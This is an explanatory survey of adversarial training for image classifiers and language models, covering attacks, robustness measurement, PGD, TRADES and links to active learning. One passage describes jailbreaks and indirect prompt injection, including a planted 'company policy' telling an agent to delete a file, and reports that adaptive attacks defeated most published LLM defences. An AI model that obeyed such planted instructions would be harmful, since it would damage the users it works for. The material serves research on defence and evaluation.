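# Adversarial training as a loop of attack and retraining, and whether modifying a trained model can replace it

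## What is an adversarial example, and what counts as robustness?

Adversarial training is a method for making a machine-learning model harder to fool. Developers attack the model, add the inputs that fooled it to its training data, retrain it, and attack the new version. Researchers developed the method mainly for image classifiers in the 2010s. Developers now also apply it to chatbots and to agents, which are language models that can take actions such as sending email. Every round needs new attacks, which take a lot of work to produce, so researchers have also looked for ways to change a finished model directly. Comparing the two approaches requires a definition of failure and a reliable way to measure it, and researchers have often measured it incorrectly.

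### What a gradient tells an attacker

An image classifier receives a picture as a list of numbers, one for each colour value of each pixel, and passes the list through a stack of layers. A typical layer multiplies its input x by a table of weights W, adds a constant b to each result, and replaces anything negative with zero, which gives max(0, Wx + b). These outputs, called activations, are the input to the next layer. The last layer produces one score per possible label. A function called softmax turns these scores into probabilities, and the label with the highest probability is the classifier's answer.

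A loss function measures how wrong a classifier's output is on a labelled example. The gradient of the loss with respect to the weights shows how the loss would change if each weight moved slightly. Training moves the weights a little in the direction that lowers the loss, and repeats this many thousands of times. An attacker can instead hold the weights fixed and take the gradient with respect to the input, which shows whether brightening or darkening each pixel would increase the loss.

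Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, were the first to show how easily small changes to an image can make a deep network misclassify it. They took an image x that a network f classified correctly and searched for the smallest change r that would produce a chosen wrong label l. Formally, they minimised the length of r subject to f(x + r) = l, with every pixel staying in its valid range. They called the results "adversarial examples" and found one for every sample they tried, in every network they studied. AlexNet, a landmark image classifier, labelled a series of altered photographs "ostrich", though the alterations were hard to see.

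The networks were far more vulnerable to crafted changes than to random noise. On handwritten digits, accuracy was still 51% under random noise strong enough to make the digits hardly readable, but 0% under crafted changes about a sixteenth as strong. Testing a model with random disturbances would therefore miss the problem almost entirely. The examples also carried over between models. Szegedy and colleagues trained networks on separate halves of the digit data and crafted changes against one of them. These changes gave the other network an error rate of 5.9% at their original size and 43% when scaled up by about 40%. Random noise of that larger size gave less than 3%. An attacker with no access to a model can thus develop an attack on a substitute.

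A year later, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, cut the search down to a single step:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓJ(θ, x, y))

Here J is the loss, θ the weights and y the correct label. Every pixel value moves by exactly ε in whichever direction raises the loss. Setting ε to 0.007, roughly the smallest difference an 8-bit image can record, changed the label that the classifier GoogLeNet gave to a photograph.

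They also offered an explanation. In a linear model with n inputs and an average weight of size m, moving every input by ε in the worst direction shifts the score by εmn. An image has many inputs, so changes too small to see add up to a large shift. A linear model that told handwritten 3s from 7s with 1.6% error had 99% error under this attack (at ε = 0.25, on a scale from 0 to 1). The attack also works on deep networks, but the explanation is less well supported for them. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) reports significantly more nonlinearity along the attack direction than along random ones, which is the opposite of what the linear explanation predicts.

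### Threat models and budgets

An adversarial example is an input that someone has crafted to make a model fail, often by a change too small to alter the input's correct label. A threat model sets a numerical limit on the size of the change and describes the attacker. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) argue in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* that it should state the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge, because otherwise nobody can test the claim that a defence works.

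An attacker may aim for any wrong label or for a particular one. For a malware detector, the only mistake that usually matters is passing a malicious program as harmless.

For images, researchers usually state the attacker's capabilities as a perturbation budget ε, the largest change allowed under some norm. The L-infinity norm (L∞) is the largest change to any single value. The L2 norm is the straight-line distance, the square root of the sum of the squared changes. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour photographs in ten classes, the usual budgets are 8/255 in L∞ and 0.5 in L2, with pixel values running from 0 to 1.

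These two budgets permit different attacks. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values. Changing all of them by 8/255 exactly reaches the L∞ limit, but the L2 distance is about 1.7, more than three times the L2 budget. Changing a single value by 0.5 stays within the L2 budget but is about sixteen times the L∞ limit. A model can therefore be robust in one norm and weak in the other, so a claim of robustness means little unless it states the norm and the budget.

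Real attackers have no reason to stay within either norm. Carlini and colleagues concede this but defend the norms, arguing that they are precise and that a model that fails against such a restricted attacker will almost certainly fail against a less restricted one. In malware detection, the size of the change may not matter at all, because the attacker can rewrite the file in any way as long as it still works as malware.

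A white-box attacker knows everything about the model, including its weights and its defence. A black-box attacker can only send inputs and see the outputs, which may be a full set of probabilities or just the final answer. Researchers mostly test in the white-box setting. One reason is Kerckhoffs' principle, an old rule of cryptography that a system should stay secure even when the enemy knows how it works. The other is that white-box access allows the strongest attacks and so gives the most accurate measurement, as *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* (2025) notes.

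### Three numbers

Clean accuracy is the share of unattacked test inputs that a model classifies correctly. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020) uses the ideal definition of robust accuracy, which is the share of inputs that the model classifies correctly under every change the threat model allows. Computing this exactly is generally intractable, so researchers run an attack and measure the share of inputs that the model still classifies correctly. The result is an upper bound on the true robust accuracy, because the attack may miss changes that would cause errors. A measured robust accuracy is therefore always relative to the attack used.

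A robustness figure also holds only for a stated perturbation budget, ε. In *Adversarial Frontiers*, Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026) argue that robustness is a curve over all budgets and that the usual benchmark figure is one point on it. When they varied ε, 17 CIFAR-10 defences moved at least five places in the L2 ranking.

Attack success rate is the share of attempts or tasks on which an attack makes the model do what the attacker wants. It is the usual measure of robustness for language models.

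### Jailbreaks and prompt injections

A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a model to produce output its developers trained it to refuse. The attacker's prompt doesn't have to stay within a norm bound. *Position* (Rando, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) explains that attacks on images need such a bound because the correct label depends on the image. An attacker who replaces a cat with a dog hasn't fooled the classifier, and the bound ensures that the altered image still shows a cat. Instructions for building a bomb are unwanted whatever the prompt looks like, so the attacker may use role-play, very long inputs or strings of gibberish.

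Success is also harder to judge. A wrong label is easy to identify, but deciding whether a response is harmful requires a judge, usually another language model. Many judges count any answer that isn't a refusal as a successful attack, even when the content is harmless. Some models also give bad answers without any attack. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026) therefore measures the percentage of evaluated responses that are violating, both for the original prompts and for their attacked versions. The difference between the two percentages is the effect of the attack.

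In an indirect prompt injection, the attacker is a third party who hides instructions in a web page, email or file that an agent reads while doing an ordinary task for the user. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes jailbreaks, which attack the designer's intent, from injections, which attack the user's.

A model should refuse a jailbreak, since the request itself is the problem, but when it encounters an injection, it should ignore the planted instruction and carry on with the user's task. One injection that Nasr and colleagues tested was a note describing a company policy that required anyone rescheduling a meeting to log the change by deleting a certain file. An agent asked to move a meeting should move it and leave the file alone. If the agent stops work instead, the file is safe, but the attacker has still disrupted the user's task.

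Prompt injection can also reduce how many of the user's tasks a model completes. *AUTO-ART* (Talluri, 2026) cites results from AgentDojo, a benchmark of simulated agent tasks, on which GPT-4o completed 69% of user tasks without an attack and 45% under injection. These figures count completed user tasks, whether or not the model also followed the attacker's instructions. Attack success rate alone does not measure this loss. It is also inadequate for jailbreaks, because a model that refuses every request has an attack success rate of zero. It should therefore be reported with a measure of usefulness, much as robust accuracy should be reported with clean accuracy.

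### Why the attack has to be adaptive

Measured robustness is only an upper bound on true robustness, so a weak attack makes any model look robust. Carlini and colleagues therefore ask for an adaptive attack, designed with knowledge of the defence. Their main worry about off-the-shelf attacks is gradient masking, in which a defence deprives the attacker of a useful gradient without removing any adversarial examples.

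Multiplying a classifier's final scores by 1,000 can be enough to stop an attack that follows the gradient, even though it changes none of the classifier's answers. The largest score is still the largest, but the top probability now rounds to 1, so the standard loss goes flat and the computed gradient rounds to zero. The attack then has no direction to follow. In *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, Croce and Hein (2020) found a published model with almost this property. Its accuracy was 79.67% under an attack using the standard loss and 40.22% once they added other attacks.

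In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) traced the masking they found to three causes: operations with no usable derivative, randomness at test time, and computations so deep that the gradient vanishes or explodes. Attackers can work around each of these. If an operation has no usable derivative, for instance, the attacker runs the model normally but substitutes a smooth approximation of that operation when computing the gradient. Seven of the nine defences they examined from a leading 2018 conference relied on masked gradients, and they broke six of those completely and one in part. Adversarial training was among the nine and showed no sign of masking.

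They also listed signs that something is wrong with the gradient: a one-step attack beats a many-step one, a black-box attack beats a white-box one, or an attack with an unlimited budget fails to reach 100% success, even though the attacker could replace the whole picture.

Researchers who proposed defences responded to the criticism by running adaptive attacks themselves, but this was not enough. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) got around all thirteen of the newer defences they examined, almost all of which had already been tested with adaptive attacks. Often, those tests had reused an attack that broke an earlier defence without adapting it to the new one.

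Croce and Hein's tool, AutoAttack, sets a common minimum for testing robustness. It runs four attacks with no settings to tune. Two take repeated gradient steps inside the budget, choosing their step sizes automatically and using different losses. A third looks for the smallest change that crosses the boundary between labels. The last is a black-box random search, which needs no gradient and so is unaffected by gradient masking. An input counts as broken if any of the four attacks breaks it. The variety matters, since one model scored 89.48% under a single attack and 0% under the ensemble. Across 49 models, AutoAttack gave a lower robust accuracy than the original papers reported for all but one, and the drop exceeded ten percentage points for 13.

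Croce and Hein offered AutoAttack, a fixed set of attacks, as a minimal test. It misses some adversarial examples, so passing it doesn't prove that a defence is robust. *Automated Discovery of Adaptive Attacks on Adversarial Defenses* (2021) presents software that tailors attacks to each defence. On 10 of 24 defences, the software found between 3.0% and 50.8% more adversarial examples than AutoAttack. Given this result, Tramèr and colleagues' claim that nobody can automate adaptive attacks may be too strong.

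RobustBench is a public leaderboard that ranks image classifiers by their AutoAttack results at fixed budgets. It excludes models that have zero gradients, contain random components or run an optimisation while classifying, since these tend to defeat standard attacks without being robust. It also flags results that look unreliable and accepts adaptive attacks from outsiders. According to *VanillaBench* (2026), RobustBench is still the most widely used benchmark of its kind, but it lists no ordinary models for comparison and so doesn't show how much robustness reduces clean accuracy.

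Language models have no equivalent standard, so a defence can look much stronger in its original evaluation than it is. Nasr and colleagues tested twelve defences against jailbreaks and prompt injections. The originally reported attack success rates were near zero for most of them, but adaptive attacks raised the rate above 90% for most of the twelve.

### The loop and direct modification

Adversarial training, in the strict sense, is a loop of attacking the current model and then training it on the examples those attacks produce. The attacks must target the current model because each update changes which attacks work. Training once on a stored collection of old attacks doesn't meet this definition, and Nasr and colleagues report that it fails quickly against an adaptive attacker.

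Direct modification means changing a trained model without this cycle of attack and retraining. In the first kind, the developer specifies a property that the network violates and computes new weights that satisfy it. The second kind adds parts to the model, such as a filter that cleans inputs or a detector that rejects adversarial ones. The third changes the model's representations, which are the vectors of activations at a given layer, for example by steering them away from patterns that precede harmful output.

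Many methods mix the two approaches. Circuit breakers are a defence for language models that disrupts the representations behind harmful answers. Nasr and colleagues group them with defences that train on attack examples, although the method seems to be a clear case of direct modification. Image researchers have often added adversarial training to another defence, hoping to get the benefits of both. Tramèr and colleagues found that many of these combinations were less robust than adversarial training alone, which they attributed to training against attacks that were too weak.

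## How does adversarial training work, step by step?

Ordinary training looks for weights θ that minimise the average loss L over examples x with labels y. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, let an attacker change every input first:

min_θ E_(x,y) [ max_(δ∈S) L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

S is the set of changes δ that the threat model allows. In their experiments, no pixel may change by more than ε. E is the average over the data. The inner maximisation is the attack, which holds the weights fixed and looks for the allowed change that raises the loss most. The outer minimisation is the training, which adjusts the weights to lower the loss on the changed input. If the whole expression came close to zero, almost no input would have an adversarial example within the budget for any attack to find. *S2O* (Jin, Yi and colleagues, 2026)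 still starts from the same objective nine years later.

Nobody can compute the inner maximum exactly for a large network, so the quality of the training depends on how closely the attack approximates it.

### Approximating the worst input

The approximation that needs the least compute is the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), a one-step attack from Goodfellow and colleagues that sets δ = ε · sign(∇ₓL(θ, x, y)). This step finds the worst allowed input exactly for a linear classifier, but a deep network's loss curves within the allowed region, so one large step can overshoot.

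Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes smaller steps and recomputes the gradient after each:

xᵗ⁺¹ = Π( xᵗ + α · sign(∇ₓL(θ, xᵗ, y)) )

Here α is the step size. The projection Π returns any pixel that has moved more than ε from its original value to the limit. The attack starts from a random point within the budget. On CIFAR-10, Mądry and colleagues used seven steps of size 2 with ε = 8, on a pixel scale of 0 to 255.

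PGD could still miss the worst input. To check, Mądry and colleagues ran it from 100,000 random starting points around each of several test images. The runs ended at many inputs that were far apart, but their final losses were nearly the same, with no outliers. The researchers conjectured that no attack relying on gradients alone would find much worse inputs, though they conceded that a few isolated ones might exist.

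*Adversarial training should be cast as a non-zero sum game* criticises the loss that the attack maximises, usually cross-entropy, which is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gives the correct label. Suppose one change to an image leaves the correct label at 40% and two wrong labels at 30% each, while another leaves the correct label at 45% and puts one wrong label at 55%. The first change has the higher cross-entropy (0.92 against 0.80), but only the second makes the model err. The paper's alternative runs a separate attack for each wrong label to raise its score above the correct label's, then trains on the most successful result. With ten classes, that means nine attacks per image. In the paper's experiments, this method also avoided robust overfitting, a decline in robust accuracy late in training.

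### One batch at a time

The full procedure repeats five steps:

1. Draw a batch of labelled training images, often 128 of them.
2. Move each image to a random point within its budget.
3. Hold the weights fixed and run K steps of PGD on every image.
4. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the weights, using the attacked images and their original labels.
5. Move the weights a small step against this gradient, discard the attacked images and draw the next batch.

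Each attack step needs one forward and one backward pass through the network, about as much computation as an ordinary update. Training with K attack steps per update therefore takes roughly K + 1 times as much computation as ordinary training, or twice as much for FGSM, eight times for the seven-step attack and eleven times for ten steps. Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, put the typical slowdown at more than tenfold. Their CIFAR-10 runs went through the 50,000 training images 100 times in batches of 128, which comes to about 39,000 updates and five million attacked images for one model.

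The procedure also needs a large enough network. When Mądry and colleagues trained small networks against PGD, some ended up giving every image the same label, although ordinary training of the same networks worked. Their largest CIFAR-10 network, trained against PGD, classified 45.8% of test images correctly under a 20-step attack, compared with 3.5% after ordinary training. Its accuracy on unaltered images was lower, at 87.3% compared with 95.2%.

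The network for handwritten digits was small enough for Mądry and colleagues to inspect what adversarial training had done. The first layer had 32 filters, and the robust network used only three. Each had a single non-zero weight, which made it a threshold. It output zero for any pixel darker than some value, so small changes to dark pixels had no effect. The researchers then tried to build these features into a network by hand, without adversarial training. PGD fooled the resulting models on every test image. At least in this early attempt, knowing some of what a robust network does was evidently not enough to build one.

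### Why attacking once is not enough

A classifier with two inputs shows why the attack has to be repeated. It computes the score w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ and outputs +1 if the score is positive. Let the weights be w = (1, −1.5), the input be x = (0.4, 0.2) with correct label +1, and the perturbation limit be ε = 0.3 in the L∞ norm. The clean score is 0.1, so the output is correct.

The attacker lowers the score as far as possible by moving each input by 0.3 against the sign of its weight. The first input falls to 0.1, the second rises to 0.5, and the score drops to −0.65. A simple training rule corrects such a mistake by adding a multiple of the misclassified point to the weights. Adding 7 times (0.1, 0.5) gives w = (1.7, 2) and raises the attacked point's score to 1.17.

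But the second weight is now positive, so the attacker lowers the second input instead of raising it. The resulting point, (0.1, −0.1), scores −0.03. Adding 7 times this point to the weights gives w = (2.4, 1.3). The lowest score the attacker can reach within the budget is then 0.11, so no allowed change fools the classifier.

| Weights | Clean score | Worst input | Score at worst input |
|---|---|---|---|
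| (1, −1.5) | 0.10 | (0.1, 0.5) | −0.65 |
| (1.7, 2) | 1.08 | (0.1, −0.1) | −0.03 |
| (2.4, 1.3) | 1.22 | (0.1, −0.1) | 0.11 |

Suppose the developer had attacked only once and then trained on the original point and (0.1, 0.5). The weights (1.7, 2) classify both correctly, so the rule makes no further change and the classifier stays vulnerable. A smaller first step would have worked, because adding 3 times the attacked point gives (1.3, 0), with a worst score of 0.13. But both classifiers get every stored point right, so the developer needs a new attack on the current weights to tell which is better.

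In deep networks also, an update that makes a model less sensitive to one adversarial example may make it more sensitive to others of the same image, according to *Extreme Miscalibration and the Illusion of Adversarial Robustness* (2024). Repeating the attack and retraining does not always solve the problem. In *Nash Equilibria and Pitfalls of Adversarial Training in Adversarial Robustness Games*, Balcan, Pukdee and colleagues (2023) treat training as a game in which the attacker and classifier take turns making their best response to each other. They prove that this process may never converge, even for a linear classifier in a simple setting where a robust solution exists.

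### Fresh attacks and collected attacks

PGD training makes new attacks in every batch and uses each of them for one update. Developers can also run the loop in rounds, attacking the model only after each round of training ends and keeping the successful attacks in the training data. *Semantic Adversarial Deep Learning* (Dreossi, Jha and Seshia, 2018) describes adversarial training in roughly this way, as retraining on the examples an attacker has found.

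In the batch version, an attack is never more than one update out of date. When training runs in rounds, the weights may change thousands of times before the next attack, and the model can develop new weaknesses that the training data doesn't expose. Collecting attacks does keep old failures in the training set, though. In the example above, a classifier retrained on every stored point would have to keep classifying (0.1, 0.5) correctly. Batch training relies on the attack to find that point again if the weakness returns.

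Whether new attacks are generated at every training update or in rounds usually depends on how much time and computation they take. For images, the gradient can be used to find a decent attack in a few passes through the network. People can't write a new jailbreak for every training example at every update, so human attacks are added in rounds. Automatic searches for adversarial text are also slow, which is one reason some developers attack a language model's hidden activations instead.

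A shortcut that takes less computation is to train on attacks made against other, similar networks. Mądry and colleagues note that this helps against attacks transferred from such networks, but PGD attacks on the trained model itself still reliably fool it.

### Is the gradient at the worst input a valid update?

Step 4 treats the attacked image as if it were fixed. Yet changing the weights can also change which input is worst, as it did in the example. Danskin's theorem, a result from the 1960s, explains why the update can still be right. Write φ(θ) for the highest value that g(θ, δ) takes over all δ in S, where g is the loss at the changed input. The theorem requires S to be compact (for the usual budgets, closed and bounded). It also requires g to be differentiable in θ, with a gradient that varies continuously in both θ and δ. If a single change δ* attains the maximum, then

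∇φ(θ) = ∇_θ g(θ, δ*)

So it is enough to find the worst input and compute the gradient there. The linear example confirms this. Its worst score is w·x − ε(|w₁| + |w₂|), and the gradient with respect to w is x − ε·sign(w). At w = (1, −1.5), the gradient is (0.1, 0.5), which is the attacked point. The training rule added a multiple of this point to w.

Most deep networks violate the theorem's conditions because they contain the function max(0, z), whose gradient jumps at zero. Mądry and colleagues regard this as harmless, since the points where the gradient jumps make up a vanishingly small part of the space and training will almost never land on one.

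The attack also finds only an approximate maximum, so the theorem does not strictly apply, as *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models* (2019) acknowledges. Mądry and colleagues argue that one can shrink S to a region where the point PGD found has the highest loss, so the update should at least lower the loss at that point. This guarantee is weaker, and a poor attack can make it useless. *Optimization and Optimizers for Adversarial Robustness* (2023) gives the example of a one-neuron network with loss max(0, θx′)² and a clean input of 0. The worst input is x′ = 1, but an attack that starts at 0 never moves because the gradient there is zero. The gradient for the weight is also zero there, so training makes no progress. Starting the attack from a random point makes this less likely.

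The problem is harder when several inputs tie for the worst loss. Mądry and colleagues stated a corollary to the theorem: at any worst input, stepping against the gradient lowers the worst-case loss, provided the gradient isn't zero. *Finding Actual Descent Directions for Adversarial Training* (Latorre, Krawczuk and colleagues, 2023) showed that this is false. Cevher, a co-author, gives a counterexample in which the loss is θδ, with δ between −1 and 1. The worst-case loss is |θ|, which is lowest at θ = 0. At that point every δ is equally bad, so an attack may return δ = 1. The gradient there is 1, so the update moves θ below 0 and the worst-case loss rises. The original proof had shown only that moving along the gradient raises the worst-case loss, but when several inputs tie, moving the opposite way can raise it too.

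It is unclear how often this matters in practice. Cevher reports that attacks from different starting points typically end at distinct changes to the input with similar losses, which matches what Mądry and colleagues saw. Exact ties are presumably rare, but near-ties can do similar damage when the update is large. In the counterexample, an update of size 1 moves θ from 0.1 to −0.9 and raises the worst-case loss from 0.1 to 0.9.

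Latorre and colleagues propose a different update, which combines the gradients from several adversarial examples of the same image. On CIFAR-10, robustness rose faster early in training and the runs were more stable. But plain PGD training still works better on networks that use max(0, z) together with batch normalisation (a rescaling of activations within each batch), and they say that current theory can't explain why. The best argument for the standard update is therefore that it works in practice, as in the experiments of Mądry and colleagues, where the loss on attacked training images fell steadily.

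### TRADES

The min-max objective trains only on attacked images and has no setting for how much clean accuracy to give up. Zhang and colleagues added such a setting in TRADES. They split the robust error, the share of inputs on which some allowed change causes a mistake, into the ordinary error and the boundary error. The boundary error is the share of inputs that the model classifies correctly but that lie within ε of its decision boundary.

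They use an artificial example to show that the two parts can conflict. Inputs lie between 0 and 1, and the correct label alternates in stripes of width ε. An attacker can always fool a classifier that labels every unaltered input correctly, because every input is within ε of a stripe boundary. A classifier that always answers +1 is right half the time, and no attack can change its answers. The example is extreme because the allowed change can alter the correct label as well as the model's answer, which the limits used for real images are meant to prevent.

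TRADES minimises a sum with one term for each kind of error:

min_θ E [ L(f(x), y) + (1/λ) · max_(x′) L(f(x), f(x′)) ]

Here f(x) is the model's vector of probabilities and x′ is any input within the budget. The first term rewards correct answers on clean images. The second penalises any difference between the model's outputs on the clean and attacked images, which pushes the decision boundary away from the data. The weight 1/λ sets the balance between the two terms.

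This also changes the attack, so that PGD searches for the input whose output differs most from the clean output, whatever the label. The difference is at its minimum at the clean image, so the gradient there is zero. TRADES therefore adds a tiny amount of random noise before the first step. The second term doesn't use the label, so it can also be computed on unlabelled images.

Zhang and colleagues measured the effect of the weight on CIFAR-10 with a mid-sized network and a 20-step attack:

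| 1/λ | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 91.3% | 26.5% |
| 0.4 | 87.9% | 41.5% |
| 1 | 87.0% | 44.7% |
| 3 | 83.8% | 49.7% |
| 5 | 81.7% | 50.6% |

As the weight grows, the model gains less robust accuracy for each point of clean accuracy it loses. Raising the weight from 0.1 to 1 added 18 points of robust accuracy and lost about 4 points of clean accuracy, while raising it from 1 to 5 added 6 points and lost about 5. On handwritten digits, clean accuracy fell by only a quarter of a point over the same range, probably because the task is easier.

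With a larger network and 1/λ = 1, TRADES reached 88.6% clean and 49.1% robust accuracy, slightly better than the 87.3% and 47.0% that the model of Mądry and colleagues reached under the same attack. At 1/λ = 6, TRADES reached 84.9% clean and 56.6% robust accuracy. Running the attack for 1,000 steps instead of 20 lowered the robust accuracy by only 0.2 points.

Other variants change one part of the basic structure. Jin and colleagues mention methods that soften the labels of attacked images, add training images made by a generative model, or look for damaging changes to both the weights and the input.

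### How one-step training collapses

FGSM training takes about a fifth as much computation as training with a ten-step attack, so researchers have worked hard to make it reliable. Its characteristic failure is catastrophic overfitting, in which robustness to PGD drops to almost nothing, often within a single pass through the data, while accuracy under FGSM rises sharply.

In 2017, Mądry and colleagues reported that their large CIFAR-10 network, trained with FGSM, correctly classified 90.3% of clean images, 95.1% of images attacked with FGSM, and 0.0% of images attacked with PGD. A developer who tested it only with FGSM would have seen higher accuracy on attacked images than on clean ones and missed the failure against PGD. At small perturbation budgets, the loss is often close enough to linear that FGSM finds much the same inputs as PGD, in which case one-step training is reasonable.

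Teymourian, Moslemi and colleagues (2026), in *SORA*, trace the collapse to the fixed step size. The attack always lands at the same distance from the image, so the network can lower its training loss by changing its answers only around that point. They trained a model with steps of 8/255 and then attacked it with FGSM steps of other sizes. Accuracy was high at 6/255 but dropped sharply at 2/255, so the smaller change fooled the model more often than the larger one. They call this epsilon overfitting. PGD takes several small steps, so it finds the changes between the image and the landing point that still fool the model.

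There is some warning before the collapse. Teymourian and colleagues compare the gradient at the start of the attack with the gradient at the attacked image. If the loss is nearly linear, the two gradients point in almost the same direction, so the cosine of the angle between them stays high. In one CIFAR-10 run, this cosine began to fall at batch 3,775, about 50 batches before FGSM and PGD accuracy visibly separated. Tracking it takes almost no extra compute, since training already computes both gradients.

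Most remedies add random noise before the step, penalise a loss surface that bends too much, or adjust the size of the step. SORA adjusts the step size, taking shorter steps when the loss surface bends. On ImageNet-100, a set of ordinary photographs, it reached 18.6% accuracy under AutoAttack, compared with 15.5% and 17.2% for two earlier remedies. On PathMNIST, a set of medical images, the earlier remedies reached only 1.9%, while SORA reached 35.5%. Teymourian and colleagues credit variety in the attack for this, but their tests on PathMNIST suggest that the step size was the main cause. Accuracy under PGD fell from 45.6% to 17.2% without the adaptive step size, but only to 45.4% without the random variation between pixels.

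Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) offer a different explanation in *Unveiling the Backdoor Mechanism Hidden Behind Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training*. They liken the collapse to a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that someone plants in a model by adding a fixed pattern, the trigger, to some of its training data. The model behaves normally until the trigger appears, then gives the planted answer. FGSM uses the correct label to compute its change, so the change can carry information about that label. In their explanation, the network learns to infer the label from the attack pattern through a separate internal pathway, and uses its normal pathway for clean images. PGD's changes lack the pattern, so the network has no defence against them.

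To test this, they trained a network on CIFAR-10 with random-start FGSM at a budget of 16/255, twice the usual size. It collapsed, ending at 76.6% accuracy under FGSM and 0.0% under ten-step PGD. They then added a penalty that discouraged the attack patterns within each class from resembling their average. The penalty prevented the collapse, and the network finished with 44.2% accuracy under FGSM and 34.0% under PGD, but clean accuracy fell from 80.8% to 73.3%.

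They also found that collapsed networks contain unusually large weights, and that penalizing these weights kept training stable in all three runs. The penalty also helped with a related problem, in which someone adds faint class-specific patterns to training images so that a model learns the patterns instead of the content. With patterns of strength 6/255, the penalty raised clean accuracy from 10.1% under ordinary training to 86.5%. At 8/255, accuracy with the penalty was only 46.6%.

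These results make the comparison plausible, but some of the evidence fits it poorly. If a class-wide trigger dominated the attack patterns, patterns from different classes should be easy to tell apart after the collapse. Zhao and colleagues found that they overlapped almost completely, and concluded that the trigger makes up only a small part of each pattern. They also found that FGSM patterns within a class resembled each other less than PGD patterns did, the opposite of what a shared trigger would suggest. The network's predictions, however, were more uniform under FGSM.

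Their fixes are still practical. They trained a collapsed network for one pass on clean images, a standard treatment for backdoors, and then resumed FGSM training. Its accuracy under PGD attack recovered to about 34%. They warn that such repairs tend to be temporary, because further one-step training can bring the collapse back.

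## Is adversarial training a kind of active learning?

Active learning is a family of methods for training a model with as few labelled examples as possible. It is decades older than adversarial training and follows a similar cycle: find the inputs that would improve the current model most, add them to the training data, and retrain. The main difference is that in active learning a person labels each new input, while adversarial training gives an attacked input the label of the original. Copying a label takes no human effort, but the label is wrong if the attack changes what the input shows.

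### Choosing what to label

Photographs and recordings are often easy to collect but expensive to label, especially when labelling requires an expert. Active learning starts by training a model on a small labelled set. A rule called the acquisition function then picks the examples to label next, an oracle (usually a person) labels them, and the model trains again on the larger set. This cycle repeats until the labelling budget runs out.

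*Robust Active Learning* (Guo, Hu and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes three kinds of query. In pool-based sampling, the algorithm ranks a large collection of unlabelled examples and requests labels for the top ones. In selective sampling, examples arrive one at a time and the algorithm decides whether to request a label for each. In membership query synthesis, the algorithm constructs new inputs and requests labels for them. Deep learning mostly uses pool-based sampling, because a single new example barely changes a network.

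Many acquisition functions pick the examples on which the model is least certain. A common measure of uncertainty is the entropy of the predicted probabilities p₁, …, p_C over the C possible labels:

H(x) = −Σᵢ pᵢ log pᵢ

Entropy is zero when the model puts all its probability on one label and highest when all labels are equally likely. Other rules pick images on which several variants of the network disagree, and the Core-set rule picks images unlike those already labeled. Random selection is the usual baseline.

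### The attack as an acquisition function

The parts of the two procedures correspond as follows:

| Part | Active learning | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| Learner | The model in training | The model in training |
| Candidates | An unlabelled pool, or any input the algorithm can construct | Every input within the budget of a labelled example |
| Query rule | Acquisition function, such as highest entropy | Attack, which seeks the highest loss |
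| Oracle | A person, who supplies a label | None; the original label carries over |
| Retraining | On all examples labelled so far | On the latest attacks, or on a growing collection of them |

Among the forms of active learning, adversarial training is closest to membership query synthesis, because the attack constructs its inputs. But the attack can construct them only near examples that already have labels.

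Because those labels are available, an attack can find mistakes that an acquisition function would miss. Suppose a cat-or-dog classifier gives a picture of a dog a 99% probability of being a cat. The entropy is only 0.06 out of a maximum of 0.69, so an entropy rule would not select the picture. The loss on the correct label is 4.6, so an attack would rate the same picture very highly. Ducoffe and Precioso (2018), in *Adversarial Active Learning for Deep Networks*, argue that adversarial examples make uncertainty a poor selection rule because networks misclassify them with strong confidence.

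The two methods also have different goals. Active learning tries to reach high accuracy on ordinary inputs with fewer labels. Adversarial training usually starts with all the labels and tries to lower the loss on the worst input within the perturbation budget. High accuracy on ordinary inputs does not bring robustness to attack. Guo and colleagues ran standard active learning with eleven selection rules on six combinations of dataset and network. The models classified up to 99.69% of clean images correctly, but their robust accuracy under AutoAttack never exceeded 0.20%.

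### When the attack changes the correct label

Suppose the correct label is +1 for any number above 0 and −1 for any number below it. A training example at 0.2 has the label +1. With a budget of 0.3, an attack can move it to −0.1, where the correct label is −1. Adversarial training would still use +1, which would push the model's boundary away from 0. A budget of 0.1 would avoid this error, but an attack could still move an example at 0.05 below 0 and cause the same problem.

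The usual budgets for photographs are small enough that such errors are rare. Some researchers have still put a person back in the loop, because they wanted to train on larger changes or because small changes mattered in their data.

Woods, Chen and Teuscher (2019), in *Adversarial Explanations for Understanding Image Classification Decisions and Improved Neural Network Robustness*, made changes to images that were large enough to alter their class. They attacked networks that were already fairly robust, because strong attacks on such networks tend to add visible features of another class. People then marked each attacked image as unchanged, unsure or no longer the original class. The researchers added only the images marked "unchanged" to the training data and retrained from scratch.

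On CIFAR-10, 1,331 of 2,731 annotations were "unchanged", so copying the labels automatically would have been wrong or doubtful about half the time. The judgement was not easy for people either, as two annotators gave the same answer on 72 of the 106 images they both saw. Adding the 1,331 images improved robustness by only about 3%, measured by how much accuracy remained above a naive guess as the attack grew stronger.

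The effect was larger on a small set of chest X-rays. An annotator checked 150 attacked images and marked 46 as unchanged. Adding these to the 199 training images raised the robustness measure to 1.7 times its original value. As a control, Woods and colleagues added 46 images picked at random from the 150, regardless of the annotator's marks, and the measure fell to 0.9 times its original value. About two-thirds of those images would have had wrong or doubtful labels. This suggests that the checking mattered and not just the extra data, but the size of the gain is uncertain because there were only 48 test images.

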